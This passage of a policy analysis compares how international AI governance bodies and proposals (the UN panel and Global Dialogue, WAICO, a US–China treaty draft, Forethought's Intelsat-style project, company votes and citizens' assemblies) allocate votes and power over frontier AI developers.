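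The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, quickly used the new procedure. NOAA reports that the company's American subsidiary applied in March to explore and mine part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Two conservation groups sued in September over NOAA's certification of the exploration application, alleging that the agency withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

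The same corporate group also works within the Authority's system through two subsidiaries, NORI and TOML, which hold exploration contracts from the Authority and have taken it to court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases before the tribunal chamber that handles seabed disputes. The group can press its claims within that system while asking a government outside it for permission to mine. An AI developer with offices in several countries could do something similar if one important state stayed out of an international body.

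However, an American permit may not keep foreign competitors off the same site, because US law claims no exclusive right to the seabed. The Convention also forbids its members to recognise mining rights that the Authority has not granted, which could make the metal harder to sell abroad.

### Why the leader shared control of satellites

The United States could put a satellite into orbit alone, but it needed foreign partners to connect international telephone calls, and Intelsat offered them. A seabed mining company, by contrast, can collect minerals and sell them at home without a foreign partner, although other countries can make its business harder by refusing to buy.

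Intelsat also delivered benefits sooner than the Seabed Authority. Its members signed when the first satellite was already on order, and they had a working service within a year. The Seabed Authority asked the United States to make payments and accept restrictions for an industry that still had not begun commercial production three decades after the 1994 agreement. American politicians lost little by ignoring it. By the time mining looked more practical, the United States had its own seabed mining law and a company ready to mine under it.

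Intelsat also gave the United States much more control at the start than the Seabed Authority would have. With 61% of Intelsat's votes, the United States could pass ordinary business alone and major decisions with a few allies. At the Seabed Authority, it would have had considerable power to block decisions but little power to pass them. That matters to a country that wants mining to begin, because it could not use a veto to get a mining code adopted.

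Intelsat and the International Seabed Authority differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered. But the United States stayed in Intelsat for 28 years after losing its majority and its veto, which suggests that it didn't need a dominant vote to stay. US control probably made the organisation easier to start, and the value of the shared network then kept the United States in, though its support fell as that value declined.

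AI falls somewhere between the two. American companies can train frontier models without asking other governments, but they want foreign customers and depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips and the machines that make them. Forethought, which has drafted a plan for an AI project modelled on Intelsat, argues that the United States relies more on its allies for advanced AI than it did for satellites. Those allies could offer access to their markets and supplies in return for votes. They would have more bargaining power before the United States built its own substitutes, just as a seabed agreement would have been worth more to Washington before it began licensing mines itself.

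Intelsat is a less encouraging precedent for dealing with a rival. The United States and its allies could build a successful telephone system without the Soviet Union, and the Soviet-led alternative, Intersputnik, did it little harm. But an AI body that won over the United States and left out China would not bind a leading developer of frontier AI.

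## The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization: who decides in today's AI bodies

The United States and China both belong to the United Nations, which since 2025 has had two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue. Neither body can make rules. China and 28 other states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. It is separate from the United Nations, and the United States has not joined it.

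### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 without holding a vote. Its 40 experts serve for three years and represent only themselves. The Secretary-General invites applications and selects 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

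The nationality limit keeps the leading AI powers from dominating the panel. American developers built more than half of the notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, but Americans, like citizens of any other country, can hold at most 5% of the seats.

The Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of panel members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and argued that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. The United States was therefore objecting more to the panel's existence than to its members, who include two Americans and two Chinese.

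The appointments to the panel went ahead over the objection of the United States, which builds the most frontier models, because the Assembly did not need consensus and no state has a veto there. European and Asian allies of the United States voted for the panel.

But the United States gave up very little by losing. The panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no right to enter a laboratory, test an unreleased model or demand a company's records. Iran had a legal duty to admit the IAEA's inspectors, although they have lost access to its bombed nuclear sites. AI developers have no such duty to the UN panel, so it depends on what companies publish or choose to share.

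### What the Global Dialogue can decide

The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in full in Geneva in July 2026, and the next meeting is due in New York in 2027. Participants can discuss safety, human rights or access to AI, but not its military uses. The co-chairs then write a summary. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules, spend money or give orders to companies.

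Participants in the Dialogue can therefore speak but have no meaningful vote. Companies are easy to admit on these terms because they gain no power to block anything, but small states gain little from attending. Zambia complained in November 2026 that developing countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue. ICANN's open working groups have the same weakness.

### The 118 states outside seven initiatives

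Part of the case for using the UN comes from an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in October 2023. Its members served in a personal capacity, and their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reflects their broad agreement, though none had to endorse every point. The body compared the membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD and the G20 and the declarations from the 2023 and 2024 AI safety summits.

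It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the seven, a figure that Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, links to the political pressure for a larger UN role. Seven states belonged to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The remaining 68 belonged to some. (Mills writes that only seven states took part in the initiatives, which would leave out 186 rather than 118.)

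The figure is good evidence that most governments had no part in writing these texts. It is weaker evidence about how many people went unrepresented, because China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, with well over a third of the world's population, each belonged to at least one initiative. The comparison also excluded regional efforts such as the African Union's AI strategy. Most of the initiatives produced only principles or declarations, so joining one gave a state little control over AI developers. The 118 states that joined none missed a chance to shape norms, but membership would not have given them a vote on what companies such as OpenAI or Alibaba could build.

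### The vote of 79 to 57

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, 79 states voted for it, 57 voted against and 47 abstained. (The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) gives 42 abstentions.)

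The draft would have the Assembly endorse the UN as a forum where governments discuss how civilian AI can help development. The text also covers support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Kommersant quotes a provision that human rights must be respected throughout the life of an AI system. Little of this sounds controversial, and several of the objections concerned the process:

| State or group | Position |
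|---|---|
| Russia (sponsor) | The draft does not duplicate existing processes |
| United States | It favours particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | It departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions begin |
| United Kingdom | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Their objections were mainly procedural |
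| Mexico (voted for) | States should respect the mandates the Assembly already gave the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia (abstained) | Poorer countries lack secured funding to take part in the next Dialogue |

Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the draft's supporters. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland voted against it. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, told reporters that the supporters wanted to build their digital future without certain countries and corporations dictating to them.

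Mills calls the vote the deepest split on AI that the UN has recorded, and contrasts it with March 2024, when the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI without a vote. The numbers support this, but some of the 57 were probably opposing a Russian text, or its timing, rather than UN discussion of AI. Nine months before that split, European governments had voted to appoint the UN's scientific panel over American objections.

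The result also depended on how the committee counts abstentions. A draft needs a majority of the yes and no votes, and this one won 58% of them. If abstentions had counted against it, as they do at the Global Fund, it would have failed with 43%. It would also have failed the budget test in the "binding triad" proposal, because the United States, Japan and the EU's members alone pay about half of the UN's budget.

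The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so approval would not require AI developers to change anything.

### WAICO's members

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

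Eight more states signed at the end of the month. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported that Dominica did so on 30 July and the other seven the next day. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an account by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
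|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
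| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November, China counted 38 founding members. SESEC's list of 37 does not include India, Japan, South Korea or any member of the European Union.

WAICO includes some of the 118 states that belonged to none of the seven initiatives, but not most of them. Five of its members (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) belong to the G20 and so were already part of one of the initiatives. At most 33 of its members can therefore come from the 118, which leaves at least 85 states outside both WAICO and the seven initiatives.

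The agreement has not yet produced a working organisation. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision (Xinhua, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running (Yicai, 2026). Neither announcement gives the number of ratifications WAICO needs for the agreement to enter into force. Intelsat's interim agreement, by contrast, took effect on the day it opened for signature.

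### The Council and its unknown voting rule

According to SESEC, WAICO's main organs are a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and it can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. Any state can apply to join as a full member, whatever its political system.

WAICO, which governments signed up to in 2026, is intergovernmental, although some commentators had promised in 2025 that companies would have votes in it. SESEC's description of WAICO's observers does not include companies either. A working group might still consult companies, and a state could appoint someone from a company to its delegation, much as the United States let the private firm Comsat cast its votes in Intelsat. But neither would give companies votes of their own, of the kind employers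 have at the ILO.

Neither SESEC's account nor the Chinese government's announcements give the Council's voting rule or explain who will pay for WAICO. SESEC adds that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing. China's power over decisions is therefore unclear and could vary widely. If all 38 members sit on the Council, common voting rules would work as follows.

| Possible rule | Needed to pass a decision | China's position |
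|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | 20 members | Can neither pass nor block a decision alone |
| One vote each, two-thirds | 26 members | Needs 12 allies to block |
| Consensus | No objections | Can block alone, as can every other member |
| Votes weighted by notable AI models built in 2025, two-thirds | 67% of the votes | Can pass and block decisions alone |

The last row is based on Stanford HAI's 2025 count of notable models. China built 30 of the 95, and the United States and South Korea built 55 between them, so WAICO's other members together can have built only about ten. China would therefore hold roughly three-quarters of the votes.

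Equal votes would give China less than 3% of the total, but China would have other sources of influence. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and China is the only member with several leading AI developers. If it also pays most of the budget, other members may hesitate to outvote it, just as recipients of Gavi's money had reason to worry about an American donor that had lost its board seat. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will be genuinely pluralist or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. A published voting rule would not settle this, but it would show whether the other members could refuse those standards.

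The voting rule may also matter less while WAICO has only its current tasks. SESEC lists three priorities: providing training and technology to countries that lack them, matching suppliers of AI with countries that want to use it, and supporting the UN's work. Members can accept or decline these benefits. In this respect, WAICO is more like the health funds than the IAEA, although the health funds, unlike WAICO, publish their voting rules and budgets.

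### Comparing WAICO with fourteen other instruments

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) tried to place the organisation among its rivals before it had begun to operate. Using public documents, they coded fifteen prominent AI instruments and institutions by who may join, what each emphasises and how much of its institutional structure is in place. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro.

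To measure emphasis, they scored each founding text 0, 0.5 or 1 on several principles and combined five of the scores:

Orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means it leans towards sovereignty and development. A second scale runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. The third scale measures formalisation from 0 to 5, with one point each for a defined membership, a published charter, a budget, a secretariat and voting rules.

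| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Openness to members | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| OECD AI principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

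Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first established multilateral body to combine three features: membership open to any state, no test of shared values, and an agenda centred on development. The only closely similar initiative in their comparison is China's 2023 declaration, which WAICO is meant to turn into an organisation. None of the eight Western-led instruments they coded received the top score for attention to the global development divide, which fits the advisory body's finding about who was left out.

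The scoring formula adds three principles and subtracts only two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 rather than 0. UNESCO's recommendation may therefore be more balanced than its position suggests. The sample is also small for a field with more than a hundred bodies. Guey and colleagues consider the objection that the International Telecommunication Union already combines universal membership with work on the digital divide. They reply that the Union is a technical agency rather than a general body for AI governance, which is fair but narrows their claim.

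The larger problem is that the study dates from June 2026, a month before the signing, so its score for WAICO rests on Chinese statements of intent, whereas the scores for some of the bodies it is compared with rest on negotiated law. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this difference and decline to predict who would join. WAICO's top score for openness therefore measures who may join, but only about a fifth of the world's states have done so. Its score for formalisation is out of date, because the signed agreement provides for a secretariat and a defined membership. WAICO would now probably get three points out of five, with none for a budget or voting rules until it publishes them.

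### Including everyone without binding developers

The UN and WAICO have both partly addressed the exclusion of 118 countries from the Western-led AI initiatives. Every state could vote on the UN's panel, and any state can join WAICO. Neither needed American approval to proceed. An AI body can evidently include many more governments than the Western-led initiatives did, and can start work even if the leading power objects.

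But they have included these governments in discussion, research and training rather than in control over frontier AI. The UN's AI bodies have no authority over companies. The Security Council can issue orders that bind states, but the United States and China could each veto any order that restricted its own developers. WAICO's known tasks do not include restricting anyone. If its Council adopted a limit on frontier models, Chinese authorities would have to enforce it on China's developers, since China is the only member with several leading ones, while American companies could continue as before.

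Governments that do want binding limits also lack a body that can set them. In September 2026, Mills reports, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier systems before release. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign. The declaration also raised the possibility of a new oversight body, but that body, like Singapore's proposed framework convention and several other designs, does not yet exist.

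Of the fifteen instruments in Guey and colleagues' comparison, the EU AI Act has by far the most power over frontier developers. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer their models in the EU. The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission cannot stop a company from training or using the model in Texas, but a developer that wants European customers has to comply with the Act, much as a domain registry has to accept ICANN's contract.

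The EU's power comes from its market, but only its member governments and elected parliament vote on its rules. A Kenyan worker whose employer uses an American model may benefit from safety tests that EU law requires, but Kenya has no vote on those tests. Kenya can vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly does not make any tests compulsory.

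## Proposals for a body with power over frontier AI

Several researchers have designed bodies that could give orders to AI developers, which neither the UN's AI bodies nor WAICO can do. They disagree about who should vote, partly because they have different purposes in mind for the body. Under one plan, the body would stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks), and two countries would hold all the votes. Under another, allied governments would build advanced AI together, and one of them would hold most of the votes. Other plans would give a say to every state, to companies and campaigners, or to citizens picked by lottery.

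### Two countries with vetoes

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, draft a treaty and comment on each article. The treaty would limit training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, they use. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit.

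Any country could join, but only members of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would vote. A technical body under a Director-General would coordinate inspections and maintain the limits.

| Decision | Who takes it | What either country could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, budget and choice of Director-General | Executive Council, by consensus | Block it |
| Change to a limit or definition | Technical body | Veto it |
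| Urgent change to a limit | Director-General, for 30 days | Stop it from lasting longer |
| Approval of a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Refuse approval |
| Order to pause a run | Technical body | Veto the order |

A French or Indian company would need signatures from both foreign inspectors before starting a medium-sized run. If the technical body ordered an American company to pause a run that had already started, the United States could veto the order.

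Deadlock could also weaken the limits over time, because either country could refuse to tighten them. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. The treaty would restrict research into such methods, but if progress continued at that rate anyway, a limit left unchanged for two years would allow models as capable as ones that once needed nine times as much computing.

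About 190 other governments would have no vote. Those that joined would have to report large training runs, restrict some research and put their AI chips under monitoring. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is a good reason to require American and Chinese consent. They also estimate that if both stopped and nobody else did, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty would therefore fail without other countries' cooperation, which is a reason to give them more than an invitation.

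The Council can expand, and the draft leaves its membership to negotiation. But if each new member also gets a veto, the Council will act more slowly. If each member independently had a 90% chance of supporting a measure, two members would both support it 81% of the time, and five would all support it 59% of the time.

The plan is fairer than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in one respect, because the two countries that make the rules must obey them. They would also pay the whole regular budget. Scher and colleagues say the Council is modeled on the IAEA board that oversees nuclear safeguards, but that board has 35 members and none has a veto. The Council more closely resembles the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, which they also cite.

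Another objection is that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, one to ten people at a private company might control superintelligence. That is a reason to prefer their treaty to a race, but it doesn't justify limiting the vote to two members instead of twenty.

### A majority share for the United States

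Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would give the United States a majority of the votes, as Intelsat did in 1964. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important suppliers to the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside it.

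| Who holds shares | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders | 15% |
| Countries that agree to stop training frontier models | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Votes are allocated by equity, but companies that own shares cannot vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Major decisions include which values developers train into the models, whether to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and whether to deploy a model.

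The nine founders together hold 67% of the equity, just over two-thirds. The United States could therefore pass a major decision with all the other founders, or with five of them and enough later members. Any four founders could block such a decision, however few shares they held.

How companies' shares are treated could upset this balance. If companies bought the full 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and only the count of founders would restrain it.

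Votes would also mean little if the United States could seize the project. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so the plan includes switches that the leaders of every founding member could use to shut them down. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six would have to agree to unlock them. These measures would let the smaller founders enforce the voting rule, which the smaller members of Intelsat could never do.

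The author concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that it may be the only feasible way to give other governments any real control over AGI, because otherwise the United States would probably decide alone. A US majority also makes American participation more likely and ordinary decisions faster.

That reply is persuasive for Britain or Japan, which would gain a say. It is weaker for Nigeria or Brazil, which would get a small share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could buy shares and join later, but the author doubts that the United States would accept it as a founder. China therefore has little reason to stop its own developers, which it would have to do for the project to have a monopoly.

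The arrangement is meant to be temporary. Members would negotiate permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members also renegotiated, and the United States gave up its majority. But by the time members of an AGI project renegotiated, the project might have helped the United States replace the chips and machinery that give its allies bargaining power.

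The author calls the plan tentative and expects many details to be wrong, but it shows how a body's purpose affects the choice of voting rule. Vetoes suit a ban because disagreement usually leaves the ban in place, while a project that has to keep building needs someone who can decide when members disagree.

### Equal votes for every state

*Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog essay by the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang, would by contrast give states equal standing in WAICO's plenary bodies, so that the most technologically advanced countries could not dominate the organisation. Huang wants WAICO to become a treaty organisation that can make and enforce binding safety standards, which goes well beyond its known tasks.

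Huang proposes an advisory council in which states, AI developers and affected communities would have an equal voice. He adapts this from the ILO, which he says gives governments, employers and workers one vote each, though governments actually have two. The larger difference is that employers and workers at the ILO vote on conventions, whereas this council would only advise. Huang does not give a voting threshold for the plenary bodies or say who would sit on the governing council, so it is unclear whether anyone could block a safety standard.

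Giving every state an equal vote might deter the leading AI states from joining. If all 193 UN members joined and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, 129 states could impose a rule on the United States and China. The 129 least populous members have less than a tenth of the world's people and almost none of its frontier developers. The United States has accepted a single vote at the IAEA, but the IAEA's members cannot vote to shut down American reactors.

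Huang proposes starting with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general principles and institutions, and adding detailed protocols as states agree on them. Joining would be safer because a state could accept the framework but refuse a protocol. But a state could also refuse the protocol that restricted its own developers, and equal votes would then give small states control over rules that applied mainly to themselves.

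Singapore has suggested a similar starting point. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He said it was too late to call for a halt, but that AI needed rigorous testing before deployment and perhaps a new institution. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

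Balakrishnan wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced AI models. He did not specify whether that meant a vote, a seat in discussions or a share of the benefits. He also did not say who could propose a rule, how many votes it would need or whether it would bind a state that opposed it. He named the ITU and the IAEA as possible models for the body. The ITU mostly recommends standards, while the IAEA inspects sites under binding agreements, so a vote in a body like the ITU would give a state much less power than a vote in one like the IAEA.

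Founders who postpone these choices may never make them. The parties to the UN's climate convention, which Garekar gives as an example of a framework convention, have never agreed on a general voting rule and still normally decide by consensus more than thirty years later.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes from an expert programme run by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. It calls for a system centred on the UN and treats representation and inclusiveness as conditions for a good one. Which UN body decides matters more than the commitment to the UN, because China could be outvoted in the General Assembly but has a veto in the Security Council.

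The report's experts and contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, which all develop AI models. Companies can influence the design of a governing body without having a vote in it.

### Votes for AI companies

Some people would go further than Huang and make companies, researchers and civil society equal partners with states. If each of the four groups had ten votes and a decision needed two-thirds of the total, or 27 of 40, blocking it would take 14 votes. The companies would then need four allies, whom they might find among researchers whose work they fund. If each group instead had to approve the decision by majority, five company votes would be enough to block it.

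The usual argument for including companies is that they understand the technology. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has argued that companies should define the limits on AI themselves. The political theorist Hélène Landemore replies that companies have a conflict of interest, because stricter limits cost them money. Companies could also share their expertise without voting, and a vote would not oblige them to disclose anything.

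A better argument is that companies may want limits that none of them can adopt alone. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models. Within hours OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. But any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. If the companies could vote for a rule that bound them all, each could support it without trusting its rivals. They might also comply more willingly with a rule they had voted for, though the ILO's record only partly supports this.

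Companies with votes could use them to hurt competitors. Leading companies could vote to require tests that smaller developers could not afford. Companies that had fallen behind could vote to pause the leader even if its model was not dangerous. Government regulators can also be biased, but they do not usually compete with the companies they regulate.

Company votes would also give some countries extra representation. If the ten industry seats were divided according to Stanford HAI's count of notable models in 2025, American developers would get about five and Chinese developers three. American companies and the US government would often want the same outcome on a proposal to restrict American AI, though they might sometimes disagree, as employers and their governments do at the ILO. India, with over four times as many people as the United States, might have one government vote and none from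 industry.

It is also unclear who should cast a company's vote. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. A delegate chosen by management might not represent these employees' views.

These objections are stronger for some decisions than for others. When a body writes a general standard for testing, companies can point out requirements that would not work, and their conflicting interests may partly cancel out. But when it decides whether one company may continue a training run, every company with a vote is either the one under review or a competitor. Forethought's plan calls for companies to help fund the project but gives them no votes, because governments would then find it more legitimate and easier to accept.

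### Who would choose civil society's delegates

Civil society's ten votes raise a different problem, since no single organisation represents the people affected by AI. Huang does not explain who would pick the representatives of affected communities. If governments did, some would pick their own supporters. If existing organisations picked their own delegates, as at the Global Fund, someone would still have to decide which organisations could take part.

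The groups best able to attend international meetings are often unlike the people they speak for. The political theorist John Dryzek makes this point in his foreword to *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023). He says that global civil society does valuable work but is demographically unrepresentative and dominated by organisations based in richer countries.

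Even a fair choice of organisations would reveal little about how many people agree with each one. The body might, for example, give seats both to an organisation that campaigns to stop the training of larger models and to one that wants cheaper access to them for schools in poor countries, without knowing how many people support either position.

### Citizens chosen by lot

Selection by lot, or sortition, avoids having to decide which organisations qualify. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed it for AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen at random hear expert evidence, take time to deliberate, and try to agree on recommendations. The members represent only themselves, but together they should resemble the population.

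The first global citizens' assembly met in 2021 to discuss the climate. Its organisers picked a hundred locations by lottery, using NASA population density data so that crowded places were more likely to be chosen (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Community organisations near each location then recruited possible members. The final group roughly matched the world's population by age, gender, income, education and attitudes to climate change.

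A second assembly, on food and climate, met in 2026 with 105 members. *The Civic Assembly*, by the Global Citizens' Assembly, explains that the lottery for members gave everyone a nearly equal chance of selection, but capped the seats for each country and region, required members from at least 60 countries, and slightly favoured those most vulnerable to climate change.

Without such adjustments, there would be one seat for every 78 million people, or 105 in total. On average, India would get about 19 seats and the United States four or five, while Norway would have roughly a 7% chance of getting one. This comes closer to one vote per person than any other design. The United States' share would be about 4%, compared with 52% under Forethought's proposal.

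A small sample can still misrepresent opinion. If half of humanity supported a limit on AI, the share in favour among 105 randomly chosen people could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An assembly should therefore require more than a bare majority before claiming to speak for the world. People who accept an invitation may also be more interested in the subject, or have more free time, than those who decline.

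The 2021 assembly met for 68 hours over 11 weeks and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. Curato and colleagues found that ordinary people could learn about a complicated subject and discuss it productively across borders. They also reported unreliable internet access, reliance on English, and members living in war zones. Some members thought their task was to learn rather than to deliberate.

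Expert advice can also influence the result. A nine-person committee was responsible for ensuring that the 2021 members received the best available evidence, and the evaluation found that the members discussed few ideas outside mainstream thinking on sustainability. AI experts disagree more than climate scientists do about the size of the danger, and many work for the developers. Whoever chose the experts could have more influence than any member of the assembly.

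People have already used the method for AI on a smaller scale. Tech Policy Press' *Public participation is essential to decide the future of AI* describes an assembly of forty randomly selected Americans from 21 states, who discussed high-risk AI by video for eight days. The assembly is evidence that non-experts will put in the time, but nobody had promised to follow its recommendations.

### Landemore's global assembly

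In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposes creating a global constitution for AI in three stages. In the first, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should not do, and have a draft ready within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and then a global assembly, convened by the UN, that could approve, amend or replace the text.

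The first stage depends on the companies that the constitution would govern. Landemore admits that the sample could be unrepresentative and that AI models are not neutral. She cites an Economist comparison of 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries, which found some models more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. She suggests that a team of models in dialogue could do somewhat better than a single one, because their disagreements might leave a record of positions taken and abandoned. She wants the later stages to correct the models' errors. She also points out that many respected constitutions began by excluding much of the population.

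Her evidence that the first stage can work also shows its limits. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. The model was less biased than the standard version in some areas. But Anthropic kept the right to decide, and in January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models that a small internal team had written with advice from some outside experts.

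In September, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, made a more specific case in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for an assembly that could help slow AI development and would be independent of AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which people do best by cooperating but settle for less if they expect others to give up.

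Suppose two governments each get a benefit of 4 if both slow down. A government that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. Slowing down is then the better choice only if a government thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. Independent inspection could raise that confidence, and Landemore and Tang also want a witness that all sides find credible. They argue that evaluators hired by AI companies cannot reassure a rival government if those companies also define the risk limits.

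An assembly would help if the race has this structure. But if racing against a government that slows down is worth 5, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, and reassurance will not change that. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is not worth having if it might ruin everyone, including the government that holds it. Governments that consider the danger small, or expect a lasting military advantage, may disagree. The proposal therefore depends on persuading leaders of the risk as well as on making promises credible.

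### Whether a citizens' body could bind anyone

Landemore compares the global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite and which has gained influence over decades. She does not claim that courts could enforce the constitution. Those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research, chips or computing power. She accepts that many governments violate the Universal Declaration, but prefers a weak shared standard to none.

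The comparison is fair, but decades are a long time for frontier AI. Governments or companies would also have to impose the penalties. If the United States ignored the assembly, its citizens' votes could not stop a shipment of chips, and the countries able to block it might have reasons not to.

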